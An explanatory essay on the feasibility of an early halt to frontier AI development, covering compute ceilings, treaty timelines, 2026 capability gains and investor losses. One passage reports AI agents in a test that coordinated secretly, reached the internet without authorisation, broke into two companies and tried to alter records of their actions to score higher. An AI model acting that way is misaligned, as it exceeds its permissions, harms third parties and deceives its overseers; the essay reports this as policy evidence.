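# Can rapid AI progress be avoided by halting frontier AI development early?

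## What an early halt means, and what it is meant to prevent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A halt is a binding stop to the development of more capable frontier systems, and a pause is a halt with a planned end. An early halt begins before people have seen many convincing displays of what the systems can do. It is meant to prevent a period of very rapid AI progress, in which AI systems would do most AI research and human institutions would struggle to keep up. Part of the case for halting early is that governments may find a technology easiest to restrict while it has impressed few people.

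### How companies build frontier systems

Companies build these systems in stages, first collecting and cleaning a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network processes those data, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when it makes mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At the time, a frontier training run cost about $500 million in computing alone, and they expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

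The next stage is post-training, in which developers refine the model with human feedback and with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and code. They then add software that lets the model browse the web or run programs. Finally, they release the model as an online service or as a file of weights that anyone can download, which can't be recalled after release.

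Better models come from more computing power (compute), better algorithms and more data. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 5 a year, and training datasets by a factor of about 2.5. More efficient algorithms had also reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of between 2 and 6 each year.

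### What a halt could cover

A government can restrict AI at each stage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates limits on training, post-training and inference, which means running a finished model. Limits on inference matter once a dangerous model exists, because a ban on further training would not stop people from running it. The three authors belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours a halt. The paper also describes a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only dozens of factories make advanced chips, and rival states could confirm a shutdown using satellite images or data on electricity use.

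MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary steps of arithmetic that chips perform. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup>, so the limit is about a hundredth of what the leading companies already use. People could keep using today's AI. Anyone with a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

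A ceiling on compute becomes less effective if research on algorithms continues. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a middling estimate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fit under the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling in a little over four years. At a sixfold rate, it would take about two and a half. Scher and colleagues therefore add legal bans on research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all intellectual work. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that inspired their draft, goes further. Its page *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that, since nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, a halt means stopping AI research and development entirely.

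The AI Futures Project, which writes AI forecasts and policy proposals, suggests a simpler kind of halt in *How to pace the US frontier*. The US government could order companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave none for training. The group admits that companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and that their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Weaker measures, such as cutting funding or moving researchers to safer topics, slow AI down without halting it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" for all of these measures, from one company slowing down to a worldwide stop.

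### Rapid progress and explosive growth

An early halt is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The acceleration comes from a loop in which AI systems that can do AI research act as extra researchers and produce better AI systems, which enlarge the research workforce again. Software improvements can feed back into this loop almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years.

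Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, progress slows even after AI has taken over all the research. If r equals 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, and a year's worth of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

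Those estimates rest on limited data and on the big assumption that nothing else gets in the way. But full automation, their starting point, looks closer than it did. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Other writers define rapid progress by its effects outside AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI systems that do research to drive a century's worth of technological development in under a decade. Economists who study the subject look at economic output instead, and call growth explosive when it reaches about 30% a year. That is roughly ten times the rate in today's richest economies, according to *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of a longer review by the research institute Epoch AI. An economy growing at 30%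 a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Epoch AI put the odds of explosive growth this century at slightly better than even.

Progress can be rapid by one definition but not the other. AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies while the wider economy grows slowly, because factories, permits and clinical trials take time. A halt on frontier development directly affects AI research, and affects economic growth only through that research.

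### Other ways rapid progress might fail to arrive

An early halt is one of several things that could stand in the way.

Technical limits could stall AI progress. Bengio and colleagues include a scenario from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls before 2030, much as the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off after 1960. Training data could run short, or experiments could require ever more compute. In a pilot study they cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that six years' worth of AI progress would soon happen in two. Skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. Both figures predate the jump in automation at Anthropic, so forecasters today would have reason to go higher.

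Economic bottlenecks are a separate obstacle. If research or production needs many steps and some of them resist automation, the slow steps limit the overall speed, however fast the others become. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) shows that economists disagree about how much this matters. Jones (2026) argues that such "weak links" could prevent the acceleration that automation would otherwise bring. Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that runaway growth is still possible in their model if automation advances quickly enough.

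Adoption may also be slow. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Such delays would hold back economic growth more than AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is trained.

Unlike limits, bottlenecks and slow adoption, deliberate restriction requires someone to decide on it. An early halt is the strictest and earliest form of restriction. Epoch AI lists regulation among the strongest reasons to doubt explosive growth, but thinks it is unlikely to hold AI back indefinitely.

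### Demonstrations, and two meanings of "early"

In this debate, a demonstration is a public display that changes people's minds about what AI can do, whether it is profitable, or whether it does harm.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI demonstrated capability by solving five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score. The result made little money and caused no harm. Coding assistants have demonstrated value. Some studies find that programmers who use them finish certain tasks 20 to 30% faster, and most programmers adopted them within a few years.

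An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 demonstrated the danger. The company had set roughly 1,200 of its AI agents, systems that act on a computer with little supervision, to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. According to Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and did all this to try to score higher on the tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast AI development, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In the same month, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across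 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

One event can be of more than one kind. AI agents that break out of a locked test environment and into two companies' systems are alarming but also clearly good at hacking, so a safety regulator and a general might draw opposite lessons from them.

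An "early" halt can mean one that starts as soon as possible, or one that starts before demonstrations have changed many minds. People often confuse the two. They nearly coincided in December 2022, when ChatGPT was three weeks old and Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, urged people worried about AI to consider slowing it down. A halt begun now, in December 2026, would be as early as is still possible in the first sense, but could well be late in the second. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the start of the year, and companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into the infrastructure for it.

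Each meaning of "early" has its own argument. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking the world's AI chips will only get harder with delay, and that the effect of a moratorium on chip production depends on how soon it starts. Those are reasons to act at an early date, whether or not AI has impressed anybody by then. The claim that restriction gets politically harder as demonstrations accumulate is about how people react, so it needs separate evidence beyond the growing number of chips.

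### Three positions, and two questions to keep apart

Some people think the world should restrict AI early, because restriction is easiest while there are few persuasive demonstrations of what AI can do. Once it is clear that AI can make fortunes or win wars, they expect too many powerful people to want more of it for restriction to be easy.

Others reply that the early chance has mostly passed. Current systems already persuade, or very nearly do, and money and national rivalry have followed.

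Others think restraint will become possible only after AI has done something striking enough to persuade governments to act. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, leans this way when he argues that political will "might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world".

Someone could believe both that the early chance for a halt has passed and that a later chance will come. The disagreement is over whether demonstrations will harden resistance to a halt or create support for one.

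All of this concerns feasibility, meaning both whether governments would adopt a halt and whether it would then stop AI from advancing. The answers can differ. In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their treaty would be technically sufficient if it came into force immediately, but they also said the political will for it did not exist.

Whether a halt is desirable is a separate question. Scher and colleagues themselves list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, some risk of authoritarian abuse and giving up the American lead. Carlsmith adds that a halt could concentrate power, or create an "overhang" of unused progress that would arrive all at once when the halt ends. He still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back for several years.

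The desirability of an early halt does affect its feasibility in one way, because a halt needs supporters. The AI Futures Project takes the danger of AI very seriously, but it cares most about slowing down late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are greatest and smarter AI could make better use of the extra time. People who agree may save their political effort for later, which would deprive an early halt of some of its most natural allies.

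## The view that AI is easiest to restrict early

People who want to restrict AI early rely on an argument that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on regulation now call it the Collingridge dilemma. In a technology's early stages, when people could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

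Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment. He thought it was worst for technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI has at least the high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

He also described how entrenchment can reinforce itself. Energy planners assume that demand for electricity will grow quickly and build extra power stations to be safe. Customers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast seems to come true. AI companies that build data centres ahead of demand could start a similar cycle, since people find more uses for computing when it is cheap. Competition adds to the entrenchment, because firms and countries racing to improve one design stop looking at alternatives.

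Supporters of an early halt conclude that AI is easiest to restrict before any of this happens, but they still have to explain why anyone would act before the harm is known.

### Why there should be less resistance at the start

A halt is easier to impose while a technology is new, because few people would lose anything by it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says that the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete, arrive quickly and go to particular people or firms, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across everybody. The winners therefore have more reason to organise than the losers, and regulators usually end up trying to restrict products that are already widely sold and have political defenders.

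A ban on training large language models would have upset a few research groups in 2018, but today it would also upset investors, employees who own shares, and anyone who has built a business on the models. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who studied under Yoshua Bengio, thinks stopping gets harder every day. In *Stop AI Now*, he points to companies growing richer, chips and data centres multiplying, and AI becoming more embedded in society and infrastructure. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, describes a 
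loop in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) in which each success attracts money, talent and competitors, which then produce the next success. He saw almost nothing in 2023 that would dampen this loop.

A halt is also easier to enforce when few organisations have the necessary skill and equipment. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print advanced AI chips. Another, TSMC, makes nearly all the chips, and only a few firms design them. Aguirre therefore thinks that governments could check a limit on compute with the cooperation of a handful of large companies. Ordinary hardware is too slow to replace these chips. He estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take a top consumer graphics card roughly a thousand years.

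Better algorithms erode this advantage. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, expects the erosion to slow down during a long halt. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he argues that money and talent would move to other industries. That is plausible if investors believe the halt will last, but if they expect it to end in six months, they have good reason to keep paying their researchers.

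Early on, rivals also don't know how much they could gain from AI. Simple economic models suggest that powerful AI would bring great wealth to whoever adopts it, which makes it hard to imagine a government holding back. Heninger replies that policymakers don't know this. They only know that somebody is telling them so, and the promises sound much like the hype around other technologies. A successful demonstration shows a rival government that the gains are real, and often gives it some idea of how to achieve them. Heninger was writing in October 2023, when the promises were easier to dismiss.

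Heninger also claims that "regulation to prevent innovation is much easier than regulation to prevent proliferation". Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need educated workers, available capital, the rule of law and a prospect of profit. These clusters are hard to build, so when regulation destroys one, it doesn't usually reappear in another country. Copying is much easier, because the designs and skills already exist and everyone can see the benefits. By his count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently.

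The contrast is even sharper for AI, since anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it on suitable hardware. Aguirre notes that a developer who starts from an existing model may also need much less compute to make a new one. Stopping the spread of a finished model is therefore close to hopeless, so preventing its creation is more attractive. But Heninger concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, so an AI cluster may be less tied to its city than a cluster of chemists.

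If followers mostly copy the leaders, stopping the leaders would slow everyone. Krueger treats it as an open question whether this would happen if only the United States halted. How long the slowdown would last depends on how far behind China is, how hard it is racing, and how much its companies rely on copying American ones.

The point about invention and spread has held up better than the others. A halt begun now could not recall the models people already have, but stronger models still couldn't spread if nobody had built them. The arguments that few people have a stake in AI and that rivals don't know what it can do grow weaker as AI gains customers and produces impressive results.

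### Stopping now or at human level

Michael Dickens, who favours a pause as soon as possible, argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) that waiting until AI reaches human level would make a halt harder to achieve. He calls an AI human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Many people who worry about AI would prefer to wait until then, because they doubt it could cause a catastrophe sooner and hope it will help with safety research.

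His first argument is a version of Collingridge's point about entrenchment, with much more money at stake. An AI that could do most jobs would be so valuable that governments would be trying to stop development just when they were most tempted to continue. Industry lobbyists would also have more to fight for.

His next reason is that restrictions would become harder to enforce as AI improves. An AI good enough to speed up safety research can also speed up research on making AI more capable. It would probably help more with capability research, because capability gains are easy to measure and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. If one person in a garage with the latest model could do AI research that once needed a team of PhDs, secret research would be much harder to catch.

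A person working in a garage would still need a great many chips to train a frontier model. But they could use AI to discover better algorithms, and enough of these discoveries would reduce the number of chips the next project needs. If a halt began before AI could do this work, its enforcers would have fewer places to monitor.

Dickens also doubts that a company would stop by itself at the last moment. Some people hope that a careful developer will build up a lead over its rivals and then use that lead for safety work. But stopping would certainly hurt the company's profits, while continuing would only possibly lead to disaster, and Dickens expects this pressure to distort the company's judgement of the risk. He says this matters more for a company acting alone than for a coordinated halt.

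Finally, AI that could replace human labour might change society so much that plans made beforehand would no longer work. But if nobody can predict politics after such an upheaval, this reason doesn't show that a halt would be harder then.

Dickens describes one way that restricting AI could become easier over time. The public already dislikes AI, and would dislike it much more if it took people's jobs. He thinks the resulting anger could outweigh the economic incentive to continue, and he hopes it will. His conclusion depends on whether the anger or the incentive grows faster, and he doesn't try to measure either. The argument about secret research is stronger, because unemployment wouldn't make it easier to inspect garages for such research.

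### Why it may be impossible to go back

Aguirre wants governments to close a "gate" at about the level of GPT-4 by setting hard limits on the compute used to train and run a model. He argues that if people hold back and advanced AI would have been safe, they can still build it later, but if they build it and it proves dangerous, there is "very unlikely to be any going back".

One reason to restrict AI early is that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it. Others will be tempted to leak or steal it, and once many people have a capability, it is extremely hard to take away. Developers also can't reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. Aguirre therefore thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe, and that the safest time to intervene is before training, when there is nothing yet to steal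 or deploy.

The comparison slightly understates the harm of waiting. Aguirre says that "almost everyone" would still benefit from AI if it came later. The exceptions include people who die of a disease that AI might have helped to cure. Patients and their families could become a powerful constituency opposing a halt, even if they had never used a frontier model.

Companies have also passed the point where Aguirre proposed stopping. The largest training runs have probably used more than ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and people have not obviously lost control of AI. That doesn't refute Aguirre, who said that he didn't know where the real threshold was and that it might lie a generation or two further on. He chose the frontier at the time because he expected the race to get harder to interrupt as systems became more powerful. The same reasoning would support stopping at today's frontier,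 or at next year's frontier a year from now. It gives a reason to stop in any year, but it can't show that a particular year is the last chance.

### How long it takes to stop

Even governments that wanted a halt would need time to arrange one. In Krueger's account, the US government would first decide to stop AI and seek an agreement with China and perhaps a few other important countries. Those countries would then have to agree on how to do it, and finally the rest of the world would have to join. He expects each step to take time, quite possibly a lot, partly because nobody will settle the details until world powers make the subject a priority.

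The United States could stop its own companies sooner. Krueger thinks that would gain a few months, or a few years with luck, before rivals caught up and the race resumed.

Katja Grace also argues that nobody can stop AI at a moment's notice, and one reader who replied to her post *AI pause the case for ASAP* guessed that governments would set a start date two years after reaching a deal. If the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute behind the best models would grow 225-fold in those two years. Dickens admits that by the time governments have the political support and legal mechanisms for a halt, halting "as soon as possible" may already mean halting at human level.

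Other readers of Grace's post thought a crude halt could come much faster. They pointed out that the US government had recently imposed controls on Anthropic's Fable model and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. One suggested the government could get about 80% of the way to a domestic halt by telling the big companies to stop and working out the details later. Another objected that restricting a model's release is very different from stopping its development, since a company can keep improving a model that the public isn't allowed to use.

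So the delay is mostly a problem for an international halt, and it supports preparing early more than halting early. Governments could draft a treaty, develop ways to track chips and open talks with China now, then wait to see whether they need to halt development. The employees who signed July's statement asked for roughly this. Someone who wants development to stop today needs another reason, such as Dickens's worry about secret research or Aguirre's about irreversibility.

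### Who would want a halt before there is evidence for one?

A halt needs support as well as low resistance. Collingridge's dilemma implies that few people will support one at the start, when the harm is still unknown. The arguments above show that resistance grows with time, but not that it grows faster than support.

In 2023 this was a serious weakness. Matthew Barnett, a critic of an indefinite pause whom Heninger quotes, called the main arguments for an AI catastrophe "abstract and divorced from any firm empirical evidence". (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's paper on halting AI.) Heninger's point about hype makes the problem worse, because a minister who can't tell whether AI will make the country rich probably can't tell whether it will destroy the country either. Aguirre thinks a widespread desire to stop would most likely require either intense campaigning or "a pretty significant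 AI-caused disaster". He hopes for the campaigning, but if the disaster has to come first, the halt won't be early.

One answer is that people can act sensibly before they are sure. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, adopts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule of treating an uncertain deadline as if it were the shortest one. PauseAI accepts that stopping too soon would forgo some of AI's benefits, but thinks the chance of catastrophe is already large enough to justify a halt. The rule is useful to someone who already believes that a deadline exists, but it gives a sceptical finance minister no reason to believe in one.

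Krueger responds to the demand for evidence of danger by asking for evidence that waiting is safe. He compares AI development to a train heading into fog, where there may be a cliff. Waiting for clear danger would work only if people could tell where the cliff was, brake before reaching it and make sure that nobody had disabled the brakes in the meantime. He doubts that they could do any of these. This is a good reply to people who agree that AI may be dangerous but want to stop later. It is less useful with people who think AI development is safe, whom a campaign most needs to persuade early on.

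Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge wanted societies to keep their options open and prefer technologies whose faults they could find quickly and correct easily. He didn't propose an early ban, and he advised against decisions that can't be taken in small steps. Supporters of a halt can use some of this, since creating an AI that nobody can control would be about as hard to correct as any decision could be. But a worldwide ban is also a very large step, so his approach fits better with a limit on compute that governments can tighten or relax as they learn more.

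Acting on weak evidence also has some precedent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites moratoria on certain genetic experiments, which scientists and governments adopted even though experts disagreed about whether the danger was real. Those experiments were unusually easy to control because the research relied on public funding and the scientists formed a small, close-knit community. The frontier AI community is also fairly small, but its work is privately funded.

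The same article puts AI among the hardest technologies to control, because the term covers many different activities and a law regulating "AI" can easily restrict the wrong ones. A limit on compute avoids much of that difficulty because it applies only to the largest training runs and doesn't affect, for example, a hospital's image classifier.

Since July, anyone arguing for a halt has been able to cite a real incident, in which AI agents escaped from a test and broke into two companies. In 2023, Aguirre had to rely much more on reasoning about systems that didn't exist yet. But the incident also showed how capable the agents were, and by then AI had the support of rich companies and many users. A halt based on such evidence has to overcome the resistance that an early halt was supposed to avoid.

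That leaves the weaker version of the view that Dickens defends. Governments may have missed the easiest time to stop, but stopping this year may still be easier than stopping once AI can do most people's jobs.

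## The view that the early chance has mostly passed

Someone can accept the whole case for restricting AI early and still not expect it to happen. If a halt is easiest before AI has impressed many people, it matters how much of that time is left. A forecaster could argue that there is almost none:

1. An early halt has to begin while there are still few persuasive demonstrations of what AI can do.
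2. Current AI systems are already persuasive, or very nearly so.
3. Governments would need years to arrange a binding halt.
4. The persuasive demonstrations will therefore arrive before the halt, so it won't be an early one.

An early halt here means one that happens before there have been many demonstrations of impressive AI. This matters only if impressive AI makes a halt harder to achieve, and some people expect it to make one easier. The rest of the argument depends on whether AI is already persuasive and whether a halt would take years.

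What counts as persuasive also depends on the audience. A mathematician, an investor and the owner of a small factory would each want different evidence, and the factory owner has seen the least of the kind they would want.

### What AI did in 2026

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%.

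Both scores came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. That setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, whereas the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% in September. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% on it in November.

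The test setup can affect scores a great deal. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described similar changes to the test of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but with the changes Sol finished all six. Some of the rise since March therefore reflects better testing, but even a rise from 1% to 70% in eight months is large.

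The results in mathematics don't depend on a test designed for AI. By July, Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026).

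In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The VP versus VNP question had been open since the late 1970s, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That month, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many people outside mathematics had heard of.

Programmers have seen AI do work they would otherwise have had to do themselves. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a widely used programming tool with about 535,000 lines of code, into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, used AI to rebuild the program behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months.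 *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. If that team had ten people earning $200,000 a year each, their pay alone would have been $2 million to $4 million.

AI is unusually well suited to rewriting software, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. Research is harder to specify, and AI's record on it is more mixed. In March 2025, the best models had an even chance of completing tasks, mostly in software, that took a skilled person about 50 minutes, according to the research group METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take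 a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. As people learn what agents do well, they will probably give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

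When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but those are the resources an AI laboratory needs most. In September the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

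Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, is more skeptical than OpenAI's staff. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model "pretty impressive" and noted several reports that it was a genuine advance. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI-3 proved AI had reached general intelligence, and he suspected the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users had complained of such problems with the newer model, even though it had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

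These are fair objections to calling AI generally intelligent, but a government can want more of it without believing that it is. Software that writes other software cheaply and can break into a rival's computers is attractive enough. Current systems are probably already good enough to make governments, investors and people who work with code or mathematics want more.

### How long a treaty takes

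The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark went from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved in under six months. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% fourteen months later. The success rate of OpenAI's research agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

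Treaties usually take longer. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was quick. Formal talks began in December 1986, governments signed the agreement in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was slower. The United States proposed a draft in August 1965, countries began signing in July 1968, and the treaty took effect in March 1970.

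If talks on a halt opened in January 2027 and moved as fast as those for the Montreal Protocol, the halt would begin in about February 2029, nearly a year after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. At the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, it would begin in August 2031.

Governments can move much faster when they want to. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after less than two weeks of talks. It took effect that October. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests on and off since 1958, so they already knew one another's objections well.

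The claim that a halt would take years therefore rests more on politics than on the time needed to draft a treaty. MIRI has already written one, and governments that were frightened enough could adopt something like it in months. Since they haven't opened talks, a forecaster has to add the time they would take to become that frightened, while AI keeps improving.

A halt by the United States alone could come much sooner, so the forecaster's conclusion applies mainly to an international one.

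### The money that followed

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. This was more than its revenue for the previous six months combined, according to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*. Revenue comes from customers who have decided that a product is worth buying now, whereas investment shows only that someone hopes AI will be profitable.

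Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company also went from an operating profit back to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Even so, if revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year.

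Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other payments for computing. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion, even if it had no other costs.

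Collingridge warned about this kind of entrenchment. Chipmakers, landlords and lenders now have a direct interest in Anthropic's growth, so they would have reason to oppose a halt even if they cared nothing about AI. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models under a ban on training stronger ones. But it has committed to buying far more computing than its current customers pay for, so it needs better models or many more customers, and probably both.

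Commitments on this scale also make a company fragile. If growth stalled, Anthropic could run short of money, and a struggling industry has less to spend on lobbying. A halt could therefore be easier after a crash in AI shares, although by then investors would probably have slowed development without government help.

### What a halt would cost investors

In May 2026 the investor Peter McCluskey estimated how a halt would affect share prices, partly because he was worried about his own shares and partly to predict how strongly people would oppose a halt.

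In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons, after job losses and some alarming accidents. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts the most powerful data centres for two years. Companies cut their spending on training by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. When the halt ends, development resumes under moderate regulation, at about half the unregulated rate.

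His middle estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would immediately fall by 28%, a loss of about $20 trillion. AI companies would lose far more than others and recover less within a year:

| Group | Immediate change | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | −69% | −64% |
| Chipmakers | −56% | −50% |
| Large cloud-computing companies | −34% | −24% |
| S&P 500 companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |
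| S&P 500 as a whole | −28% | −18% |

McCluskey says the exact numbers depend on some fairly arbitrary assumptions, and he tries several. The immediate fall in the index ranges from about 19%, if AI is one important technology among several and most of its value comes from existing models, to about 36%, if AI drives the whole economy and its value depends on new training runs. The length of the halt makes surprisingly little difference. A one-year halt lowers the index by 27.5% and a four-year halt by 29.6%.

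The assumption about growth matters more. McCluskey supposes that by 2028 investors will expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040 if there is no halt. AI revenue would then reach about $200 trillion a year, well above the world's current annual output. Most of the loss in his model comes from giving up that future growth, and share prices can fall only to the extent that investors had expected it. He expects investors to start anticipating it mainly in 2027, when AI surprises them. A halt announced before that should therefore cost them less than his middle estimate, which favours acting early.

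A fall of 28% would be painful, but governments have accepted falls that large before. The S&P 500 lost about a third of its value in five weeks in early 2020, while governments were closing shops and schools to slow Covid-19 because they believed the alternative was worse. McCluskey expects only moderate pressure to weaken a halt on economic grounds, and he thinks voters who fear for their jobs would push the other way. His estimate suggests that governments are unlikely to adopt a halt casually, but it doesn't rule one out.

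### A forecast from 2023

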